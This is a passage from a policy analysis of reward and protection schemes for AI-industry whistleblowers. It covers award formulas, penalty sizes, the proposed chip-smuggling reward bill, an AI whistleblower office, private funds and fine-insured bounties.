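At a discount rate of 10 percent, a five-year wait like Kim's raises the sanction needed from $33 million to $54 million. If a lawyer also took 40 percent of the award, the sanction would have to exceed $89 million.

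An EU case could take even longer. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft rules would restart that period after any of six investigative steps, up to a limit of ten years. The extra time would help investigators examine complicated models, which might raise p. But a ten-year wait would raise the $33 million figure to $86 million, even before any appeal.

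These calculations don't account for people's willingness to report out of conscience. Someone who is almost willing to report without a reward may need only part of her loss covered, so the formula's result is closer to an upper limit than to the payment every report would require.

### Givati's model and the limit on rewards

In a 2016 economic model, the legal scholar Yehonatan Givati studied how large a whistleblower's reward should be. According to Beri and Baker's summary, he found that it should rise with the wrongdoer's expected gain from breaking the law and with the whistleblower's losses from reporting it.

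As a simplified example, suppose one employee knows about each violation, every report leads to a $100 million fine, and no violation comes to light in any other way. The company doesn't know how much the employee would lose by reporting, but thinks any loss between zero and $10 million is equally likely. She reports if the reward exceeds her loss. A $2 million reward therefore leads to a report 20 percent of the time, so the company's expected fine for breaking the law is $20 million. This deters any violation worth less than that to the company.

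If the violation is worth $60 million, the chance of a report must reach 60 percent, which requires a reward of $6 million. If employees' losses from reporting range up to $20 million, each reward must double to persuade the same proportion of them to report.

Beri and Baker argue that both quantities are unusually high in AI, because a developer that gets ahead by cutting corners could gain a great deal, and employees who report it may be giving up very lucrative careers. They therefore suggest a share above the SEC's 10 to 30 percent, unless the sanctions are large enough to make up the difference. A 50 percent share would reduce the sanction needed in the $2 million example from $33 million to $20 million.

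The share has an upper limit because the reward must stay below the sanction. Otherwise, an employee and her company could gain by arranging a violation. If the fine were $1 million and the reward $10 million, the company could skip a test, let the employee report it, pay the fine and split the remaining $9 million with her. Rules against rewarding people who planned the violation would help, but only if investigators discovered the arrangement.

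This limit makes small penalties a serious obstacle. With a one in five chance of an award, the engineer needs $10 million to justify risking $2 million. The sanction would have to exceed $10 million even if she received almost all of it, so a legislature couldn't give her enough reason to report by raising AI whistleblowers' percentage of a $1 million fine.

### Penalties that grow with the company

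Legislators could raise the sanction by tying it to the company's size. Ganz and Koch recommend this for fines on companies that retaliate against whistleblowers, because AI companies often have annual revenue above $5 billion and can treat a fixed fine as a cost of doing business. The same argument applies to fines for safety violations. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, $33 million is less than 0.7 percent of that revenue.

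Basing fines on a percentage of revenue works less well for smaller developers. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in SB 53, the EU's 3 percent would produce a maximum fine of about $15 million and an award of at most $4.5 million. An employee with a one in five chance of receiving that award could justify losing at most $900,000. Young AI companies can also pay their staff heavily in equity long before they have much revenue, so the employees with the most to lose may work for companies that face small fines.

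California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have based penalties on the cost of the computing power used to train a model, with up to 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. If that computing power cost $100 million, the first penalty could have reached $10 million. This would have allowed large penalties against companies that spent heavily before earning anything, but it would also have favoured developers that could train dangerous models cheaply.

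A large maximum fine is a poor guide to the size of a reward if regulators seldom impose it. The EU must consider the gravity and duration of a violation and keep the fine proportionate, so one skipped test might cost a provider a small fraction of the 3 percent maximum. Until the Commission has decided some cases, an employee can't estimate her share of a fine.

A very large fine could also produce an award far bigger than anyone would need to offset a lost career. Ten percent of a €9 billion fine, for example, would be €900 million. A law could cap the award without reducing the fine. Beri and Baker warn that introducing a very generous scheme all at once could give companies an argument against other rules, such as compulsory audits. They suggest that starting with a few laws and extending the scheme gradually may work better.

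### Paying for a broken safety promise

A state could also pay a set amount for proof that a developer had violated its published framework. This would suit evidence like the engineer's. If the developer promised in the framework to run a particular test before release, an official can check the logs for it without deciding how dangerous the model is.

SB 53 already supplies the legal basis by making a breach of the framework a violation. But a reward would give developers a stronger reason to write vague frameworks. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including how the company sets danger thresholds and manages the risks of internal use, but leaves most of the details to the company. A developer can still weaken its framework, though it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days, which may be embarrassing.

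Regulators could set minimum tests and require companies to keep dated records of them. Missing records could then count as a violation, so a company could not escape a penalty by writing nothing down. New York's new AI office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act and can consider further reporting requirements.

Even a perfectly clear framework wouldn't support a large award under the present penalties. In California, the award would have to stay below $1 million, and a developer might accept an occasional fine of that size to launch on time. Awards for reporting broken promises therefore also require larger penalties, both to deter the company and to allow a larger award.

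### Fixed payments and the Justice Department's experiment

A fixed payment does not depend on how much money is collected. An agency could pay as soon as it confirmed a report, without waiting for a company to lose its appeals, which might make payment likelier and faster. An employee gains financially on average from reporting when p × R exceeds C, where p is her chance of being paid, R is the payment and C is her loss from reporting. If she would lose $2 million, R must exceed $10 million when her chance is 20 percent, but only $2.5 million when it is 80 percent.

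A whistleblower who will receive a fixed payment also has no financial reason to delay reporting until the fine grows. But reporting a trivial breach would earn as much as reporting a serious one unless the agency set payments by severity, as companies do in bug bounties.

On 20 October 2026 the US Justice Department (2026) announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, a test of early payments for reporting fraud. It pays $10,000 to $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges, while most federal programs pay only after the case and any appeals are over. The department argues that more certainty about the amount and timing will encourage people to come forward quickly. Whistleblowers can still qualify for a larger award if the case ends in a heavy penalty.

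The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) does not require a large fine, but the case must involve health care or fraud on programs run by certain federal departments. The tip must be voluntary, original, truthful and in writing. The whistleblower must cooperate fully and must not have actively taken part in the fraud. A report that an AI company skipped its safety tests would not qualify on that basis alone. A report that a hospital knowingly billed Medicare for worthless AI readings might qualify, but only if prosecutors charged somebody with a crime.

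*New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says* (Viviani, 2026) describes a $25 million program, which would cover about 830 awards of $30,000. An award that size might persuade a billing clerk who needs money while she looks for another job, but it is less than three weeks' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. Even with an 80 percent chance of receiving it, the engineer could justify losing at most $24,000 by reporting.

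Edward Baker (2026), in *The Joker's Wild*, urges whistleblowers and their lawyers to be deeply sceptical of the new program. He argues that it largely duplicates older ones, including the False Claims Act and a Justice Department program for reports of corporate crime. The corporate program also covers health care fraud, but pays only when the defendant forfeits more than $1 million. Baker doubts this threshold matters much, since prosecutors should concentrate on the largest frauds anyway. He also thinks the new program will be less transparent than the existing ones and could further weaken the rule of law. But he accepts that people who have risked their careers have reason to worry about waiting years for payment.

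His objection about duplication is weak when applied to AI safety, because no existing program pays people for reporting a skipped test alone. The $1 million threshold also matters much more for AI safety, since it would exclude even California's largest penalty for a single violation.

A stronger objection to early payment is that it rewards an accusation before a court has tested it. If the charges later fail, the whistleblower may already have spent the money. An AI agency could wait to pay until it has examined the company's records and given the company a chance to reply, rather than paying when a complaint is filed or an investigation opens. This would usually take less time than a trial.

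A percentage scheme can also pay early if the case moves quickly. The Justice Department's antitrust division started a reward program in mid-2025 and made its first award, of $1 million, on 29 January 2026. The company, an online auction platform for used cars, had agreed to a $3.28 million fine, according to National Law Review's *DOJ’s Antitrust Division Makes First-Ever Whistleblower Award* (2026). The award was about 30 percent of that fine. A negotiated settlement made this speed possible, and an AI developer that disputed every test result could delay payment much longer.

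Combining the two kinds of payment would mainly help with timing, because the engineer might receive some money while she still had rent and legal bills to pay. Suppose she has a 40 percent chance of an early $500,000 payment and a 20 percent chance of later receiving 30 percent of the sanction. The early payment is worth $200,000 on average, so it lowers the sanction needed to offset her $2 million loss only from about $33 million to $30 million.

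### Who would fund the awards

A scheme that pays more than it collects in sanctions needs another source of money, such as a levy on developers. A 0.1 percent levy on ten developers with annual revenue of $5 billion each would raise $50 million a year, enough for five awards of $10 million. This would extend New York's plan to charge large frontier developers a fee towards its regulator's expenses. Every developer would pay whether or not anyone reported it, and the regulator rather than the accused company would decide who received an award.

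The government could instead pay awards from general tax revenue. This would avoid a dispute with the industry over a levy, but legislators could cut the budget in any year, and an employee deciding whether to risk her job would have to trust that the money would still be there when her case ended. She would have more reason to trust a fund that had already set aside several years of awards.

Whichever source funds the awards, fixed awards larger than the sanction would bring back the danger of staged violations. A $10 million award would be safer if the company were also fined more than $10 million, even if the fine went to the state and the award came from a separate fund.

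Charities could pay for information without waiting for a new law, including information about dangers that broke no rule. But they can't demand a company's records to check a report, and an employee who gave them trade secrets would lack the federal protection that covers confidential reports to officials and lawyers. A safer role for charities is to reduce what a whistleblower loses. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, the nonprofit that Koch runs, already offers defence grants and helps insiders find lawyers, some of whom work for free. A grant that saved the engineer $200,000 in legal fees would be worth as much to her, on average, as an extra $1 million on an award she had a one in five chance of receiving.

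## Proposals to adapt reward schemes to AI

The AI-related reward scheme closest to becoming law concerns chip smuggling rather than safety tests. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but smugglers evade the restrictions. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate passed on 20 May 2026, would pay people who report smugglers.

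### Rewards for reporting chip smuggling

Reports would go to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls. If a report led to a fine, the department could pay the whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the money it collected. The sponsors modelled the scheme on the SEC's.

Suppose a logistics manager at a server distributor in Malaysia sees that chips sold to a local data centre are going on to China. She doesn't have to be American to qualify for an award. She can file through a secure website, or anonymously through a lawyer, but to earn an award she must submit her information under penalty of perjury. The department has 60 days to decide whether her report is credible, and must open a formal investigation if it is. It must update her within 90 days of her report and at least every 90 days after that, but it can withhold anything that might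 compromise the investigation, including the fact that it exists.

The bill sets no minimum fine for a reward. If the distributor had diverted only 20 chips worth $25,000 each, the fine could be $1 million at most, and the manager could still receive up to $300,000. An earlier version would have excluded her because it had the SEC's threshold of more than $1 million, according to an *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that supports the bill.

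The SEC must pay whistleblowers who meet its conditions, but under the Senate's text the department "may" pay them. Officials who disliked the program would therefore have more room to refuse awards.

The bill is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In June the bill's House sponsor, Kean, proposed adding the whole text to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version was stalled, MeriTalk reported. A week earlier, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks, had listed three other chip measures due to go into the Senate's version, but not the whistleblower bill.

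### Why smuggling suits a percentage reward

The U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, according to *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025). The maximum penalty therefore grows with the size of the violation, unlike California's $1 million limit. If a distributor diverted $100 million of chips, the fine could reach $200 million and the award $60 million. A manager with a one in five chance of an award could justify risking $12 million to report the diversion, but only $60,000 to report one violation of California's law.

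Sales of this size happen. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. The House committee voted 44 to 0 for a separate bill to raise civil penalties for export violations, which would also raise the possible awards.

Chip smuggling is easier to prove than unsafe training. Chips are physical objects, and their sale leaves invoices and shipping records. An investigator has to establish who sold them, where they went, whether a licence allowed it and sometimes what the seller knew, but not how dangerous the buyer's models are. An official who receives an engineer's logs showing that a company skipped biological-weapons tests may first have to determine whether the company had promised to run them, and then how much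 the omission mattered.

More people are also in a position to notice smuggling. Grunewald lists employees of exporters, server manufacturers, distributors, resellers and data centre operators. When dozens of people have handled a shipment, it is harder to work out who reported it than who reported a test result that five researchers have seen. A logistics manager can probably also find another employer more easily than a researcher who has fallen out with a frontier developer.

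The government needs outside help to detect export violations. In June 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia. Its largest known chip case came to light only after an outside research firm, TechInsights, took apart a chip from the Chinese technology company Huawei and recognised the work of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei had used front companies to get more than 2.9 million AI chip components from TSMC. TSMC may face a fine of $1 billion, and IAPS calculates that whoever reported the violation could have earned $300 million.

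An insider could also supply evidence that a company knew what it was doing, such as an email in which a salesman jokes about the real customer. A dismantled chip can't provide that evidence, and Grunewald writes that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without it.

The Treasury already runs a reward program for reports of money laundering and sanctions violations, and BIS has encouraged people to send export tips there. But a tip earns an award only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action, so the whistleblower gets nothing when BIS alone imposes the penalty. The new bill would make those tips eligible for awards too.

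### Where the chip rewards could fail

The main difficulty is collecting the fine. Many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia with no presence in the United States, so BIS may need a foreign government's help to make them pay, and even then they may not have the money. A reseller with $500,000 in assets can divert $100 million of chips, and the manager who exposed it would receive at most $150,000 instead of $60 million.

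Grunewald of IAPS acknowledges this problem but replies that many of the companies involved are large and have assets in the United States. That is a good reason to expect some big awards, but it also means the scheme would pay least for reports about the smugglers who are hardest to catch by other means.

The program is meant to encourage reports that lead to forfeiture of property as well as fines, but the U.S. Senate based the award only on fines. If the manager's report led agents to seize the chips but nobody paid a fine, the manager would receive no award.

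The bill also restricts awards for people who learned of a violation through compliance or audit work. In export control, these are often the staff who check customers, so they may be the first to notice that a buyer looks fake. They must usually wait 120 days after telling a supervisor or a senior legal or compliance officer before they can qualify, and the chips may have arrived by then. The bill waives the wait when the company is obstructing an investigation or when reporting is necessary to prevent "significant financial harm". The financial-harm exception resembles one in the SEC's rules, where the victims are investors, but it fits chip smuggling badly because Congress is worried about military harm.

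The bill does not exclude people who took part in the smuggling from awards, unless they obtained their information by committing a crime or are on a government sanctions list. It bases the size of an award on accuracy, relevance, timeliness and usefulness, and does not explicitly instruct the department to pay accomplices less. These rules may bring in good evidence, since accomplices know the most.

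Grunewald thinks people are unlikely to stage violations to collect rewards, because the award is always smaller than the fine. An employee could still profit by secretly causing her employer to break the rules, since the employer would pay the fine, but Grunewald knows of no case of this under similar programs.

A new fund financed by fines would pay for awards and running costs. Grunewald argued that the penalties BIS already collects, a median of about $13 million a year since 1996, would be enough to start the program. Under the text that the Senate passed, however, the fund would receive fines only from cases that began with or depended on a whistleblower's information. Until the first such fine arrives, BIS would have to pay the costs from its own budget, which was $191 million in fiscal 2025. Its investigators would therefore have to divide their time between the first reports and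 their other work.

An agency that keeps the fines it collects may become too eager to impose them. IAPS therefore wants to limit the fund to awards and the program's core work. The Senate went further and allowed BIS to spend the money on enforcement in general, but only after paying all outstanding awards. At the end of each year, any surplus goes to the Treasury, limiting how much BIS could gain.

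None of this money would go to people who report what a developer does with chips it bought legally, such as training a model and skipping its safety tests.

### An AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker propose a single office for the whole AI industry that would receive tips about breaches of AI regulation, investigate them and reward the people who sent them. Awards would come out of the sanctions, at the SEC's percentages or higher, though auditors and others who already have a strong incentive to find wrongdoing might receive less.

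Two of the ten recommendations concern money: a large percentage for the whistleblower, and sanctions high enough to cancel the gain from breaking the law. Two more concern safety and go further than most proposals. Besides a ban on retaliation, they include witness protection for people who face violence, because four of the 30 whistleblowers studied had received death threats. Under them, the office would also accept anonymous tips and protect its computers well enough to keep the senders' names secret.

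The other recommendations cover the office's day-to-day work. It should have enough staff, publicise itself through press releases and compulsory training, and show potential whistleblowers that it acts on reports. In at least 40 percent of the cases studied, the whistleblower had doubted that anybody would act. The office could also include an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

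The advice service may be the most useful of these ideas for AI, because an employee who wrongly believes that her confidentiality agreement forbids a report needs correct information before she needs an award. The service would have to keep her questions from the investigators until she decided to report, and preserve her place in line so that a colleague could not get ahead of her by filing while she was taking advice.

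Staffing would be harder. Critics say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort its tips, according to Beri and Baker. It received 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, which would be 540 to 900 per person. An AI office would probably receive far fewer, but each would take longer to assess. If it received 500 a year and an expert needed two weeks for each, it would need about 21 experts for the first assessment alone, and it would have to compete for them with the companies it investigated.

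Beri and Baker deal almost entirely with how to attract tips. The largest gap in their proposal is that it leaves open which AI rules the office would enforce. The office could give the engineer advice, anonymity and a quick decision, but if her company had broken only California's law, the most she could receive would still be a share of a $1 million fine. The office is best seen as an addition to a law with substantial penalties, and the United States has no such law for AI safety.

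They knew of only one other paper devoted to designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's "AI Whistleblowers" (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own.

### Bills that protect without paying

The best-known federal bill on AI whistleblowers, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, offers no reward. Senator Charles Grassley introduced it in May 2025. As introduced, the bill covers employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They can report to a federal authority, to Congress or to someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem.

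A worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to federal court if the department had not decided it within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and other damages. The company could not use an employment contract to make her give up these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration.

Supporters offered the measure as an amendment to the defence bill in June 2026, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have worked on drafts that also focus on protecting whistleblowers. In October the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Congress to pass Grassley's bill.

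Ganz and Koch take the same approach in their guide to good AI whistleblowing law, which recommends revenue-based fines for retaliation but no awards.

There is a good case for protecting whistleblowers before offering them rewards. Protection can cover reports of dangers that break no rule, and it requires no award fund or formula. It also helps people who would report out of conscience and might be put off by a reward. An award clause in a federal law would currently have little effect, because Congress has set no penalties for unsafe AI development from which awards could be paid.

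But protection against retaliation may not cover a worker's losses. Suppose the median Anthropic engineer, who earns $557,000 a year, loses her job for two years after reporting. If about half her pay is salary, double back pay would be about $1.1 million. That is generous to someone paid entirely in cash, but it would not replace $2 million in lost equity unless the court also awarded damages for the equity. She would have to win a lawsuit to get any of this money. If her career suffered without the company retaliating, she would have no claim.

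Congress may not have to choose between awards and protection from retaliation. The chip bill combines awards with reinstatement and double back pay, and the Senate passed it unanimously. Its supporters had an easier task, however, because the wrongdoers they described were smugglers supplying China. American AI companies would oppose a bill that paid employees to report them, and the awards would give them another reason to object. Congress could avoid a dispute over awards for now by passing the protection alone and adding awards if it later creates penalties.

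### Private money

Donors could act before Congress does. The easiest way is to pay for lawyers, as the AI Whistleblower Initiative does with its defence grants. Such grants raise few legal problems because they pay for advice and representation rather than for information, but they do little for an employee who is mainly afraid of losing her shares.

A fund could address that fear by promising to replace the equity. It might pay an insider up to $2 million, but only if her employer cancelled her shares or shut her out of a share sale because she had reported a safety violation to a public authority. If 20 people reported and 12 of them lost $2 million each, the fund would pay out $24 million.

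Such a promise is closer to insurance than to a reward, and it would have insurance's usual problems. An employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work could file a report first, then claim she was dismissed for reporting. A company could let an employee who reported it keep her shares but not invite her to the next share sale, and the fund would have to guess whether she had lost anything. Shares in a private company have no market price, so the fund and the employee could disagree by millions of dollars about their value.

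Paying for the information itself would carry much more legal risk. US trade secrets law treats persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy as an improper way to obtain a secret, so a developer could sue a charitable fund that bought its test results from an engineer who had signed a confidentiality agreement. It could also sue the fund for interfering with the agreement. The engineer would lose the legal protection she would have had if she had taken the results to a regulator instead.

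Even a payment that involves no secrets can create legal problems if the whistleblower later testifies. Federal law makes it a crime to pay a witness because of her testimony under oath before a court, a congressional committee or a federal agency, with exceptions for expenses such as travel and the reasonable value of her lost time. A fund that promised an employee $2 million for testifying against her company would risk prosecution and ruin her credibility as a witness. It would be safer for the fund to compensate her for a documented loss and to owe her the money regardless of what she said.

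The donors' motives would be an issue in any case. Some might be rival developers or short-sellers. Others might sincerely want to stop AI development altogether, but the company's lawyers would still tell a court that its opponents had paid for the accusation. A fund could reduce these suspicions, though not remove them, by publishing its donors' names and letting independent trustees decide on payments. An insider who cared most about being believed might still prefer to take no money.

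### Fine-insured bounties

The most radical proposal, the fine-insured bounty, would give the whole fine to whoever proved the violation and require everyone who might be fined to carry insurance to cover the fine.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a bounty system for crime in general. He argued that police and prosecutors have a monopoly, weak incentives to solve cases and wide freedom to decide whom to pursue. Private bounty hunters would compete, and the first to prove a crime in court would collect the bounty. Most criminals can't pay a large fine, so Hanson would require everyone to have an insurer that guaranteed payment. The insurer would then have a reason to keep its clients from committing crimes, and could offer a lower premium to those who accepted closer monitoring.

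In 1974, Gary Becker and George Stigler suggested letting private enforcers keep the fine. William Landes and Richard Posner objected a year later that this could produce too much enforcement, because raising a fine to deter people also attracts more enforcers.

Under an AI version of this system, the law might set a fine of $100 million for releasing a model without a required test and make every frontier developer buy insurance against the fine. If the insurer thinks there is a 3 percent chance in a given year that someone will prove a violation, it has to charge at least $3 million to cover the expected fine. If it can reduce the chance to 1 percent by spending $500,000 on inspecting test records, it saves a net $1.5 million. The insurer would therefore have a financial reason to look for missing tests before a release, without waiting for a tip.

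A $100 million award would give the engineer a very strong reason to report, because a 2 percent chance of winning it would justify risking $2 million. A start-up that had spent its investors' money on computing power could no longer escape a large fine by being unable to pay it, because the insurer would pay.

The same large award would tempt people to lie. Someone who thought forged test logs had a 1 percent chance of fooling a court would expect to gain $1 million on average from trying, compared with $300,000 if the award were 30 percent of the fine. The law could require accusers to carry insurance as well, and could fine those who fabricated evidence. An honest engineer might then need an insurer's approval before reporting, and an insurer that also covered AI developers might be slow to give it.

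Collusion is a more basic problem. Let F be the fine and s the share that goes to the person who proves the violation. If that person is secretly working with the company, she can hand her share back, and the violation costs the two of them only

(1 − s)F.

| Share paid to the accuser | Cost of a $100 million fine after collusion |
|---|---|
| 30% | $70 million |
| 80% | $20 million |
| 100% | Nothing |

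When the accuser receives the whole fine, a company can break the rule, have a friendly employee prove it first, and lose only its legal costs. Insurance makes this worse, because the insurer pays the $100 million fine, which the company and its employee can then divide. Insurers would try to recover the money from companies that broke the rules deliberately, but they would have to prove the arrangement. Keeping part of the fine for the state would restore some deterrence but reduce the award.

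Insurance also weakens deterrence because a company that has already paid its premium loses little more if it is caught, unless the insurer raises its premium afterwards or leaves it to pay part of the fine. Deterrence then depends on whether the insurer can judge the risk, and insurers have almost no past cases of skipped safety tests to base prices on, compared with millions of car accidents. They might charge so much that only the largest developers could afford to operate, or refuse to offer cover.

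The remaining objection is that people would start to watch one another. If any colleague could get rich by proving that a team broke a rule, engineers would hesitate to write down that a test had gone wrong or ask whether a shortcut was acceptable, and safety work depends on their doing both. Some would also collect evidence by searching files and recording meetings unrelated to their jobs. The risk is smaller if the bounty covers only a few clear prohibitions, such as training a very large model without a licence, because an honest team then has little reason to worry about a misunderstanding.

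### Rewards in international agreements

Countries that agreed to limit AI development would each have a reason to cheat while the others held back. Beri and Baker suggest that an international whistleblower program could discourage cheating by making discovery more likely. They also propose giving S visas, which let foreign informants live in the United States, to people who report violations abroad. Current law reserves those visas for people with information about criminal organisations or terrorism, so Congress would probably have to expand eligibility.

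Rewards set as a percentage of a fine would be hard to use under an international AI agreement, because a government that secretly broke the agreement would be unlikely to pay a fine. The other members would have to fund fixed awards in advance. An engineer who exposed a state program could also face prison for espionage, so a safe country for her family might matter more to her than the money.

The table compares the proposals.

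| Proposal | Who receives reports | Payment and its source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Commerce Department | 10–30% of the fine collected | Foreign smugglers may not pay; does not cover safety |
| AI whistleblower office | A new public body | 10–30% or more of the sanction | Needs AI laws with large penalties |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal authorities, Congress or the employer | No reward; compensation from an employer that retaliates | Offers no gain for reporting |
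| Private fund for lost equity | A public authority | Up to the whistleblower's loss, from donors | Losses are hard to prove; donors' motives are suspect |
| Fine-insured bounty | A court | The whole fine, from the company's insurer | Collusion, false accusations and surveillance |
| International program | A body set up by the agreement | Fixed awards from member states | The whistleblower may face prison at home |
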